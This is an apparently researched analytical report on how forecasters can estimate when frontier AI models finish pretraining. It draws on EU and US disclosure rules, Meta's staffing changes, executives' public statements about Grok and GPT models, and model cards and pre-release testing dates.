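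Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers the compute used and the training time. The Commission's AI Office and national regulators can request it. The standard form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has fields for the length of training in both calendar days and chip-days. Forecasters could use these figures to learn how long past runs took, but the figures are confidential, and without a start date they wouldn't show when a run finished.

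Providers must publish a summary of the training data by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The Commission's template has a field for the latest month in which the provider collected data. Like the data cutoff on a model card, this month is the earliest that training could have ended. The summary usually comes out with the model, so it is too late to help make a forecast but can be used to check one.

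The United States briefly had a rule aimed more directly at future training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about "ongoing or planned" training of models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the existence, location and total power of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months.

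Those reports would have given officials, but not the public, something close to a schedule of training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the quarterly rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The law covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so some duties can apply before training ends. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a report that includes the release date, but the law doesn't require it to disclose when training started or finished.

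Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Such a summary could reveal that a company has a powerful model months before its release, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. However, it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report might mention a model in training, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose a training date.

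| Rule | Trigger | Who receives the information | Training date required? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing that the model will | European Commission | No, but the notice itself has a date | The model's place on a list |
| EU technical documentation | A general-purpose model on the EU market | AI Office and national regulators, on request | Duration only | Nothing |
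| EU data summary | Release in the EU | Everyone | No, but it gives the latest month of data collection | The whole summary |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ a second | Commerce Department | Ongoing and planned training | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training | The public at release; a state office for incidents and internal risks | No | A report with the release date |
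| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The public at release; a state office for incidents | No | A report at release |

None of these laws makes public the day a training run ends. Voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, have so far revealed more about base models.

Under the kind of law Amodei proposed in November, companies would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, Mathur reports. This would create an official record near the start of each run. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. To enforce that wait, a regulator would have to define "finished" and know when the first model was finished. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period.

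## Hiring and team changes

Pretraining needs specialists, and developers often recruit and reorganise them in public. Forecasters who use this evidence assume that a company recruits before a training run, gives a team responsibility for it, and moves people to other work afterwards. If so, staff changes could reveal a run months before it ends. They could also show what a data centre is being used for, which satellite images can't.

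| Staff change | What it would predict, if informative | Time left until pretraining ends |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts for pretraining researchers | A run that the company hasn't started | Six months or more |
| A new team responsible for pretraining | A run in preparation | Three to nine months |
| Pretraining staff move to post-training or to the next model | The end of a run | None |
| Senior pretraining staff leave | The end of a run, or trouble with it | None, or longer than planned |

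The lead times are guesses based on an assumed three-month training run. The first lead time also includes at least three more months to hire someone and settle the training recipe.

Each of these changes has other possible explanations. A company may advertise a job because someone has left, or keep an advert open across several models. Departures are harder to interpret. A departure suggests that the run is over if the researcher was waiting for the project to end, but it suggests a delay if they left because the project was going badly. A forecaster who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether to make the predicted date earlier or later.

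### Meta's new laboratory

Meta is a useful test because reporters followed its staff changes closely and an approximate completion date later leaked. In June 2025, after developers had panned its Llama 4 models, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

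On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. He named eleven new researchers and engineers and said Meta would start research on its next generation of models, alongside updates to Llama 4.

The descriptions of the eleven recruits were a misleading signal of Meta's next major release, which had a new base model. Three mention post-training, and only one mentions pretraining: Jack Rae's, which says he had been a technical lead for it on Google's Gemini. A forecaster who counted specialities might have concluded that Meta was preparing to post-train the Llama updates.

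Counting recruits by speciality is also unreliable because the same people work on several phases. Rae had led work on Gemini's pretraining and reasoning. Another recruit, Ji Lin, had helped build GPT-4.5, OpenAI's image generator and several reasoning models.

Job adverts would have been little help in tracking these hires. Zuckerberg wrote that he had spent months meeting candidates himself, and a separate Fortune article (2025) describes him phoning them with offers of at least $2 million a year. One researcher told the magazine that this was probably low for pretraining specialists. Such people may be scarce enough for their moves to make the news, but no one can tell from those reports when a training run will start.

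In August Wang split the organisation into four teams. He described one of them, TBD Lab, as "a small team" working on pretraining, reasoning and post-training (quoted in Field, 2025, *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Because one team covered every phase, its staff could move from pretraining to post-training without outsiders noticing. So the most useful signal in the table above, reassignment at the end of a run, might never have appeared.

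Meta also paused most hiring for its AI division that month. The pause could have meant that the team was complete and ready to train, but Meta said it was planning its 2026 budget.

Reports of departures were misleading too. Three people had supposedly left TBD Lab by the end of August, but a Meta spokesman told Field that two of them had never started there. The third left after less than a month. Others who announced they were leaving had worked elsewhere in the division, which employed thousands of people.

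On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but none from TBD Lab, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) adds that Meta was still recruiting for its superintelligence work. An outsider could have taken the cuts as a sign of trouble and expected a delay, but Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to decide, which would suggest faster progress.

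### Avocado and Muse Spark

Meta's new model was codenamed Avocado. Megan Fu, a product manager at the laboratory, wrote in an internal memo that it had finished pretraining and still needed post-training, according to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026) dates the memo to 20 January 2026. The Information reported it on 4 February. If the leaked memo is genuine and accurate, pretraining ended by 20 January.

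Fu's memo came 204 days after Zuckerberg's. If the run took 90 days, the new laboratory had at most 114 days to prepare for it, unless work had begun before the announcement. A 90-day run that ended on the day of Fu's memo would have started on 22 October, the day of the layoffs, so anyone who postponed their forecast because of the layoffs may have done so just as training began. The actual start date isn't public, and the run may have been shorter or finished earlier.

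Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April. Vanian (2026), in *Meta debuts new AI model, attempting to catch Google, OpenAI*, reported for CNBC that the model was originally codenamed Avocado. eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (2026) says the same, but may have relied on CNBC. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) doesn't mention the codename, but its technical claims are consistent with Fu's description of Avocado. Fu wrote that Avocado was ten times as efficient as Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, and the announcement says that Meta's new recipe matches Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

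Muse Spark is therefore almost certainly the product of the Avocado project. Whether it uses the base model Fu described is a little less certain, because Meta could have trained another version under the same codename. If the base is the same, the release lag was at least 78 days.

Meta also said in the announcement that it had rebuilt its pretraining methods "over the last nine months", or since about July 2025, which matches Zuckerberg's memo on when the work began. But pretraining had ended by January, so any improvements from the last two or three of those months came too late for this base model and were presumably for larger ones.

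In March, between the end of pretraining and the release, Meta created another AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a vice president. Kahn quotes an internal memo that describes its job as building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". A forecaster might have guessed from this that the next model was in post-training. That was true, but The Information had reported a month earlier that pretraining was over.

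Many observers saw the new organisation as Zuckerberg's hedge against Wang's longer-term research, so it could also have looked like a sign of trouble. Other reporting seemed to support that view. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, the New York Times' sources expected no release before May. Meta released the model more than three weeks before May.

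At the end of June 2025, a forecaster using only the staff changes might have allowed one to nine months for preparation and three for the training run, which gives a completion date between the end of October 2025 and the end of June 2026. The later events would have done little to narrow that range.

| Date | What staff changes alone could support | What later became known |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | A new base model is likely, finishing between October and June | Pretraining ended by 20 January |
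| Late August 2025 | Meta has a team for the run, which may or may not have started | The start date is still not public |
| 22 October 2025 | Meta is protecting the team, so the project is probably still going | Pretraining ended within 90 days |
| March 2026 | The model may have reached post-training | Pretraining had been over for at least 40 days |

The first forecast was correct, but a forecast with an eight-month range is hard to get wrong. Choosing a sensible range for the preparation is also easier when the answer is already known.

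### How often teams change anyway

The August split followed a series of restructurings over the previous six months, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. The October cuts and Saba's organisation came later. When a company changes its teams this often, some changes will come shortly before a training run ends even if the two are unrelated.

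How much a staff change should move a forecast depends on how much more often such changes happen when a run is ending than when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer will finish pretraining this quarter. Reorganisations happen in 60% of quarters in which a run ends and in 50% of other quarters. After seeing a reorganisation, the forecaster should raise the probability to

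(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 34%

That is hardly worth the effort, but if reorganisations happened in only 10% of the other quarters, the same news would raise the probability to 72%.

Both sets of percentages are invented. Estimating the real ones would require dated staff changes and completion dates from several developers, including staff changes that weren't followed by a completed run. The same applies to job adverts and departures. A forecaster would need to save adverts as they appeared, because companies can edit or remove them, and check whether a departing researcher had worked on pretraining. Meta provides one approximate completion date, which isn't enough to estimate either percentage. Staffing is therefore an untested signal and shouldn't move a forecast much by itself.

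### One researcher and many agents

Pretraining teams may also be too small for changes in a company's total headcount to matter. Meta's TBD Lab was a small part of a division of thousands, and the company could cut 600 jobs without affecting it. A start-up now claims that one person did what many in the industry thought needed a team of about a hundred.

Mirendil (2026), a San Francisco company that makes tools for automating AI research, says that one researcher working with AI agents pretrained its coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. The researcher set the direction and judged the results, while the agents ran the experiments and worked out why some failed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports the company's claim that the agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

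The claim comes from a company that sells this way of working. It announced the model three weeks before announcing $1 billion in new funding. Its evidence for the model's quality is a test it ran itself, in which Mirendil-Base came second of five models at predicting code from seven outside repositories. The test is reasonable for a base model but narrow, and it doesn't show whether the model can fix real software.

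The project was also small by frontier standards. Its computing budget, which included early experiments and the agents' own usage, was less than a fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. A run on hundreds of thousands of chips has more hardware to maintain, and its failures cost far more, so a large developer would have good reason to keep more people on it.

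Even so, Mirendil's staffing would have been a poor guide to its schedule. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that its founders left Anthropic in December 2025. That was about ten months before the company announced the model. One had co-led a team trying to build an AI scientist and the other an effort to automate AI research, so their leaving was weak evidence about Anthropic's pretraining. vc.ru's *Стартап Mirendil, разрабатывающий ИИ-инструменты, которые ускоряют создание других ИИ-моделей, привлёк $200 млн* reports that Mirendil had about 20 technical staff by the summer, but an outsider couldn't have known that one of them would direct the pretraining project.

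If agents can do this work at larger companies, they will mostly shorten the preparation for a training run. Suppose a team needs six months to prepare and three to train. If agents halve the preparation time, the model is ready after six months instead of nine, with no change in headcount. The run gets shorter only if the agents raise utilisation or fix failures faster. A forecaster who relied on how long teams of that size took in the past would predict a date three months too late.

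杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Mirendil expects computing, data and researchers' judgement to replace specialist labour as the main constraints. If Mirendil is right, a new computing contract should be a better clue to a developer's schedule than a round of hiring.

Mirendil has also published its training progress, which is much more useful to a forecaster than its headcount. In October it said that training of two larger models, Large and XL, was 80% and 19% complete, and that it would continue to post updates. A forecaster needs at least two figures for the same model to calculate its pace and estimate a finish date. For example, if XL went from 19% to 39% in 30 days and continued at that speed, it would need about another 92 days.

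## What companies and executives say about training

Mirendil's progress percentages are unusual. Most of what developers disclose about a training run comes in a sentence of a blog post, a reply on social media or a remark on stage, often before the model has a public name. Such a statement can be more useful than months of satellite images because the speaker may know the run's status. Its value depends on the claim and on who makes it.

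| Statement | What it implies for the completion date | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "We have started training" | The start date plus the usual length of a run | The run may be longer than usual, or the developer may start again |
| "It is in training" | Some time after the statement | "Training" may mean trial runs or post-training |
| "It will finish by June" | June, plus an allowance for slip | The speaker may be optimistic, or mean the release |
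| "It has finished" | No later than the statement | "Finished" may refer to a different phase |

For a three-month run, the first statement implies that training will finish in about three months. The second implies that it will finish anywhere from the next day to three months later, with a midpoint of about six weeks.

Official posts usually go through lawyers and press officers, which makes them less likely to be false but more likely to be vague. Executives speaking for themselves are more specific, but they have reason to say the next model is close, because customers, recruits and investors like to hear it, and they seem to face few consequences if it is late. A remark that hurts the speaker's own company deserves more trust. On 10 November 2026 Musk told a user of X that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he had no commercial reason to say. He also predicted,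 as IBTimes UK reported, that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", which he did have a commercial reason to say.

Leaked memos, such as the one about Meta's Avocado, were written for colleagues, so their writers had less need to impress the market. But a manager may still want to raise morale, and the leaker chooses which memo to release. Rumours from outsiders are the least reliable, because the person repeating them may have misunderstood the claim and loses little if it is wrong.

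### The rumour that GPT-5 would finish in December 2023

On 27 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Siqi Chen wrote on Twitter, "i have been told that gpt5 is scheduled to complete training this december" (Chen, 2023). Chen ran a financial software company, had no known role at OpenAI, and didn't name his source. He also wrote that OpenAI expected the model to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most mental work. Later in the thread he said this expectation wasn't a consensus inside OpenAI, but he didn't qualify the date.

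Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* called Chen an expert and told readers to expect GPT-5 later that year, but Chen had written only about the end of training. Sam Altman said OpenAI waited six months after training GPT-4 to release it, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). With the same wait, a model that finished training in December 2023 would have come out around June 2024.

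When Altman spoke by video to an audience at MIT on 13 April, he was asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He objected that an early version had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and said, "We are not and won't for some time." The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) gives the same account. The denial was convenient for Altman, since the letter seemed less urgent if OpenAI had no such run to pause. But a false denial would have been risky, because many employees would have known the truth.

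Altman's denial didn't strictly contradict Chen. A 90-day run ending on 31 December would have started on 2 October, nearly six months after Altman spoke, and six months could count as "some time". Altman gave stronger evidence against Chen's claim in a late 2023 interview with the Financial Times, quoted in the writer Alan D. Thompson's log of GPT-5 news. Asked what GPT-5 would be able to do, Altman said that "until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us". If OpenAI hadn't started training by then, a large run could hardly finish in December.

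The rumour probably didn't describe any model that OpenAI finished on that schedule. Chen's source may have known of a real plan that OpenAI later changed, which would fit the word "scheduled". There is also a small chance that the date was nearly right by accident. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 shares a base with GPT-4o, then pretraining of that base ended before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, perhaps close to December 2023. Neither Chen nor Altman could have meant that, because OpenAI hadn't yet decided which model to sell as GPT-5.

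The belief persisted after the denial. *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold Markets, says people commonly believed that GPT-5's training had begun in 2023, soon after OpenAI finished GPT-4.

### "Recently begun training its next frontier model"

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI gave forecasters a much better starting point by writing, in a post about a new safety committee, that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). The company did not disclose the model's name, its size or an end date for training. Traders on Manifold immediately lowered the odds of a GPT-5 release that year.

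The circumstances gave OpenAI a reason to mention the model. PBS reported that Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of advanced AI, had resigned and accused the company of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had also left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. The new committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. The committee would look more useful if training had just begun than if it were nearly over, so OpenAI had some incentive to say "recently" even if training had started some time before, though it had no obvious reason to invent the run.

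If the run started between 1 and 28 May and lasted 89 to 104 days, as the six largest runs in Epoch AI's table did, pretraining would end between 29 July and 9 September.

Two news reports later put the end of Orion's training in September. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, cited anonymous sources in reporting that OpenAI had "finished an initial round of training" for Orion that month. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model* (2024), The Verge reported that OpenAI researchers had held a happy hour that month to celebrate the end of training. If the May announcement was about Orion, a simple forecast would have been about three weeks early at worst and might have been right.

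OpenAI has never said publicly that the run that began in May produced Orion. The dates fit, and OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, before any other model of that size. But The Wall Street Journal reported at least two large runs, so the May run could have been a second attempt. Traders on Manifold had given a 34% chance that a reputable outlet would reveal that OpenAI had abandoned an earlier attempt at GPT-5 to start the May run.

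OpenAI's description of the model proved less accurate than its timing. In May 2024, OpenAI expected "the next level of capabilities". Fortune (2025) reported that the technical paper released with GPT-4.5 contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI deleted within hours without a clear explanation. A forecaster looking for a model that OpenAI called "frontier" could have wrongly ruled out GPT-4.5.

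The Verge reported that Orion had finished training in September, that Microsoft was preparing to host it as early as November, and that OpenAI planned to launch it by December. On 25 October 2024 Altman replied "fake news out of control" but didn't say which claim was false. A day later an OpenAI spokesperson said that Orion would not come out that year, according to The Decoder (2024). It didn't, so either The Verge was wrong about the December launch or OpenAI had changed its plans. Bloomberg's sources later supported the September completion date. Anyone who took Altman's reply as a denial of the whole report would have dismissed the best completion date available.

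OpenAI offers few dates to check. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had traditionally avoided giving clear dates for GPT-5. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first", a remark that included no date. He was more definite when a release was close. On 12 February 2025 he announced that OpenAI would ship GPT-4.5 next, and the company did so 15 days later.

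OpenAI's own engineers may not have known when training would finish. In the company's video about GPT-4.5, a team member said that the estimated finish on their status tracker had "constantly shifted from, let's say, two years to something tangible". Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, takes this to mean that training initially ran far below the predicted speed and that the team improved it during the run. So an honest internal estimate made early in a run could have been more than a year too late. The team member may not have meant two years literally, but the remark still suggests that estimates can be too late, while outsiders mostly worry that a stated date will be too early.

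### Musk's dates

Unlike the heads of other large developers, Musk often says when training will end, sometimes in replies to strangers on X. His audience includes shareholders, since SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, went public in mid-2026. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports that in November he told an investor conference his "best guess" was that annualised revenue would reach $500 billion by December 2027. His schedules for Grok will probably be as optimistic as his claim about Colossus 2's power in January.

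| Model | When he stated the date | What he said would happen | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | Release at the end of 2024 | Released 17 February 2025 | 48 days |
| Grok 5 | November 2025 | Release by the end of March 2026 | Not released by 10 November 2026 | At least 224 days |
| 1.5 trillion parameters (Grok 4.5) | Late May or early June 2026 | Release in mid-June | Released 8 July | About 23 days |
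| 2 trillion parameters (probably Grok 4.7) | 18 July 2026 | Initial training done by about 26 July | Exact end unknown; Grok 4.7 released 21 September | None to 57 days |
| Grok 4.8 | Mid-September 2026 | Initial training done that week | Done by 10 November | None to about eight weeks |

Only the last two rows concern the end of pretraining, and neither has an exact date for when it actually ended. The first three concern releases, so post-training and testing could account for their entire delay. For example, Musk posted in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, but the product came out seven weeks after the new year began.

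Musk posted on 25 May 2026 that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model had finished training. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) dates the post to 5 June and links to the blog of Basenor, a shop that sells Tesla accessories. NDTV Profit gives the date as late May, which agrees with the post. A forecaster who used the blog's date would place completion 11 days too late and calculate a release lag of 33 days instead of 44.

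Both outlets also report the mid-June release target, but neither quotes Musk giving it, so it may come either from him or from someone's reading of his posts. Tech Times warned at the time that mid-June was "a target, not a guarantee".

### Which Grok had two trillion parameters?

On 18 July 2026, Musk said that the 2-trillion-parameter model would finish initial training the following week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026), a Chinese report that identifies the model as Grok 4.6. On 12 August, 17 days after the end of that week, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the model's release. If Grok 4.6 was the 2-trillion-parameter model, the run was at most 17 days late and may have finished on time.

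But according to the developers, Grok 4.6 has 1.5 trillion parameters, and Grok 4.7 is the model with the larger base. The confusion may have come from the Chinese headline, which says that Grok 4.6's training had entered its final stage and that the 2-trillion-parameter model would finish initial training the next week. That reads naturally as news about two models, but the article's first paragraph treats them as one.

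Grok 4.7 is therefore the likelier product of that run. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported its launch on 21 September, 57 days after the end of the stated week. Post-training must have taken up part of those 57 days. If Grok 4.7 had the same 44-day lag as Grok 4.5, its run ended around 8 August, about two weeks late. That is only a guess from one earlier model, and the run could also have finished on time if the model spent longer in post-training.

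Musk's September statement about Grok 4.8 is just as hard to score, because his November post didn't say when pretraining had ended.

On 28 June, Musk also said that the company would release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. It released Grok 4.5 in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 in September, but then fell behind. On 10 November, Grok 4.8 still had no general release date, although Musk planned a limited rollout that week. Grok 4.6 also extended an existing model, so a forecaster who had counted a new pretraining run for every release would have counted at least one too many.

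### What happened to Grok 5

Grok 5 has the longest delay in the group. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish article from June 2026, says the company had already postponed the model several times. Musk told an investor conference in November 2025 that the model would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin.

When the company announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, it also said that "Grok 5 is currently in training", as quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026). Investors had good reason to want that sentence in a funding announcement. A forecaster who believed it and assumed a 90-day run would have expected pretraining to end by 6 April at the latest.

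More than ten months after the funding announcement, Grok 5 was still unreleased. A single pretraining run lasting from January to November would have taken at least 308 days, far longer than any language model run in Epoch AI's table. The run may have ended months ago without an announcement. The company may also have restarted it with a different design, used "in training" to describe early trial runs, or renamed the model. The 1.5-trillion-parameter model finished training 139 days after the January statement, which is a plausible length for a large run, but no public evidence connects it to the model the company was then calling Grok 5.

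As of 10 November 2026, the latest guidance was Musk's prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months, or between about 10 January and 10 February 2027. The prediction is about quality, but if Grok 5 is also released in that window, it will arrive 285 to 316 days after the end of the quarter he first gave investors. He didn't say whether pretraining had finished.

### Weeks ahead and months ahead

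The dates Musk gave months ahead slipped further than the ones he gave weeks ahead. He gave about six months' notice for Grok 3, which came out 48 days late, and about four and a half months' notice for Grok 5, which is more than 224 days late. None of the three dates he gave weeks ahead can have slipped by more than about two months.

The pattern disappears when delays are measured as a share of the notice given. Grok 3's delay was about a quarter of its notice. The mid-June target for Grok 4.5 first appeared at most three weeks ahead, and the model came out slightly more than three weeks late, so even a date three weeks away can slip by more than a few days.

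The comparison also mixes milestones, since both long-range dates are for releases, while two of the three short-range dates are for the end of pretraining. Pretraining may keep to schedule better than releases do, in which case the difference has little to do with how far ahead Musk was speaking. Separating these explanations would require long-range statements about pretraining alone, along with known completion dates.

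Five statements about one company's models are far too few to estimate a rate. Only two have a measured slip, both for releases, and the average is 36 days. Grok 5's final slip isn't known yet, but including it at its current minimum raises the average to 98 days. Leaving it out would make Musk's dates look much more reliable than they are.

The short-range record doesn't give a dependable limit either, because it consists of three statements, none of which slipped by more than two months. If 63% of such statements slipped by that much, three in a row would still avoid it about 5% of the time, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. A forecaster therefore can't confidently rule out any failure rate below 63%.

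For now, forecasters have to rely on judgement rather than a formula. When Musk says that initial training will end next week, it seems reasonable to treat that week as the earliest likely date and to keep some probability on the following two months. When he names a quarter that is months away, his statement is mainly evidence that the company intends to build the model. Other developers' delays may be longer or shorter, and OpenAI has given too few dates to compare.

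Statements that training has already finished have a better record. Musk said this about Grok 3 and Grok 4.5, Meta said it about Avocado in its memo, and anonymous sources said it about Orion. A release followed each statement about six weeks to six months later. The releases don't confirm the exact day training ended, but none of the four claims has turned out to be false.

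## Working back from a model's release

Developers announce a model's release date, so a forecaster can estimate when its pretraining ended by subtracting a typical release lag. If models usually come out three months after pretraining, a model released on 1 October probably finished pretraining around the start of July. This method mostly dates past runs, but forecasters can use those dates to see how often a developer trains a new base model and to score earlier predictions.

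The hard part is choosing the lag between the end of training and release, because only a handful of large models have a published or leaked date for when training ended.

| Model | What had ended, according to the source | When it ended | First public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "Training", almost certainly pretraining | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
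| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", phase unclear | About January to April 2024 | June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | An "initial round of training" | September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | 150 to 179 days |
| Grok 3 | Pretraining | By early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | At least six weeks or so |
| Muse Spark | Pretraining | By 20 January 2026 | 8 April 2026 | At least 78 days |
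| Grok 4.5 | Pretraining and some supplemental training | By 25 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 | At least 44 days |
| MAI-Base-2 | Pretraining | 7 to 30 September 2026 | None by 15 October 2026 | At least 15 days |

OpenAI itself gave August as the date GPT-4 finished training. It didn't say which phase of training it meant, but it spent the following months testing and adjusting the model, so it is very unlikely to have meant post-training.

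The entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on Dario Amodei's statement in January 2025 that the model was trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions, in June and October 2024, and he didn't specify which he meant. If both versions share a base model, the lag between training and the June release was two to five months. If he meant a separate base model for the October version, the lag was six to nine months. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training.

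The last model in the table is Microsoft's. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company pretrained it in 38 days between August and September, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. A 38-day run that began no earlier than 1 August can't have ended before 7 September, so this one ended between 7 and 30 September, a window of about three weeks. Hardly any other large model of 2026 has a completion date known as precisely.

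The median lag between the end of pretraining and release is about three months for the six released models, if each minimum is treated as the actual lag and each range is replaced by its midpoint. The true median is presumably longer, since three of the six lags are minimums. The lags range from about six weeks to more than seven months. For a model released on 1 October 2026, this would put the end of pretraining between mid-February and mid-August, with a central guess of early July or a little before.

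A developer's own past lags are probably a better guide than the median for all developers. OpenAI's two models took at least five months, while SpaceXAI's may have taken only six or seven weeks. But OpenAI's lags are from 2022 and 2024, and nobody outside the company knows whether they still apply. Nearly all of the 2026 pauses affected post-training, which is a reason to expect longer lags.

### What model documents add

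The technical documents that developers usually publish with a model can narrow the range of possible finish dates. The data cutoff, also called the knowledge cutoff, is only a weak lower bound, because a developer has to collect and clean the data before training on it.

LLM Stats, a database of models, lists August 2025 as the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 11 December 2025 as its release date. If the cutoff applies to pretraining, pretraining ended between 1 August and 11 December. If OpenAI stopped collecting data on 31 August and started a 90-day run the next day, the run would have ended on about 29 November. That would have left 12 days for post-training and safety tests, which is hard to believe. Either the run was much shorter than 90 days, OpenAI added the newest data partway through, or the August data went into midtraining and the original dataset was older.

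The third possibility is the most serious for this method, because a midtraining cutoff gives no bound on pretraining. SpaceXAI avoids the problem in its model card for Grok 4.6 by giving two cutoffs, January 2026 for pretraining and June 2026 for supplemental training. If Grok 4.5 has the same base, as seems likely, its pretraining ended between 1 January and Musk's post of 25 May. A forecaster who saw only the June cutoff and applied it to pretraining would have concluded that pretraining ended in June or later, after Musk had announced that it was over.

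The date when outside testers get access to a model gives a latest date for the end of pretraining. Testers normally need a model that can follow instructions, so by then pretraining is over and at least some post-training has been done. miclchen collected the published access dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, and recommends checking them against the original documents.

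| Model | First dated outside access | Public release | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About ten weeks |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
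| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

For most of these models, the access date puts the latest possible end of training only one to four weeks before release, because testers tend to get models late. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and another evaluator, Apollo Research, decided it couldn't give a formal assessment of that model. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If developers gave testers that long, the latest possible end of training would move to at least four weeks before release.

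GPT-4o's testers had the longest access, but the bound is less certain because OpenAI gave them snapshots from "different stages of training". This probably means stages of post-training, but it could include a base model that OpenAI was still improving.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its system card narrows the range of dates when pretraining could have ended. According to the card, as miclchen quotes it, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April. Pretraining had therefore ended by 2 April, and some post-training must also have taken place before the tests. Even the small Olmo 3 needed about nine days of post-training. If GPT-5.5 needed at least as long, its pretraining ended by 24 March.

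The earliest date comes from The Information, which reported on 2 December 2025 that OpenAI was refining one new model, codenamed Garlic, and had started work on a bigger one. Some outside readers later inferred from the order of OpenAI's releases that the bigger model was GPT-5.5. If they are right, pretraining ended between 2 December and 24 March, a range of 112 days. Subtracting the lags in the first table from an April release gives a range of about 200 days, from late August to mid-March, so the two dates would cut it nearly in half. A 90-day run that had just begun at the time of the report would have ended on about 2 March, which makes the later part of the range more likely.

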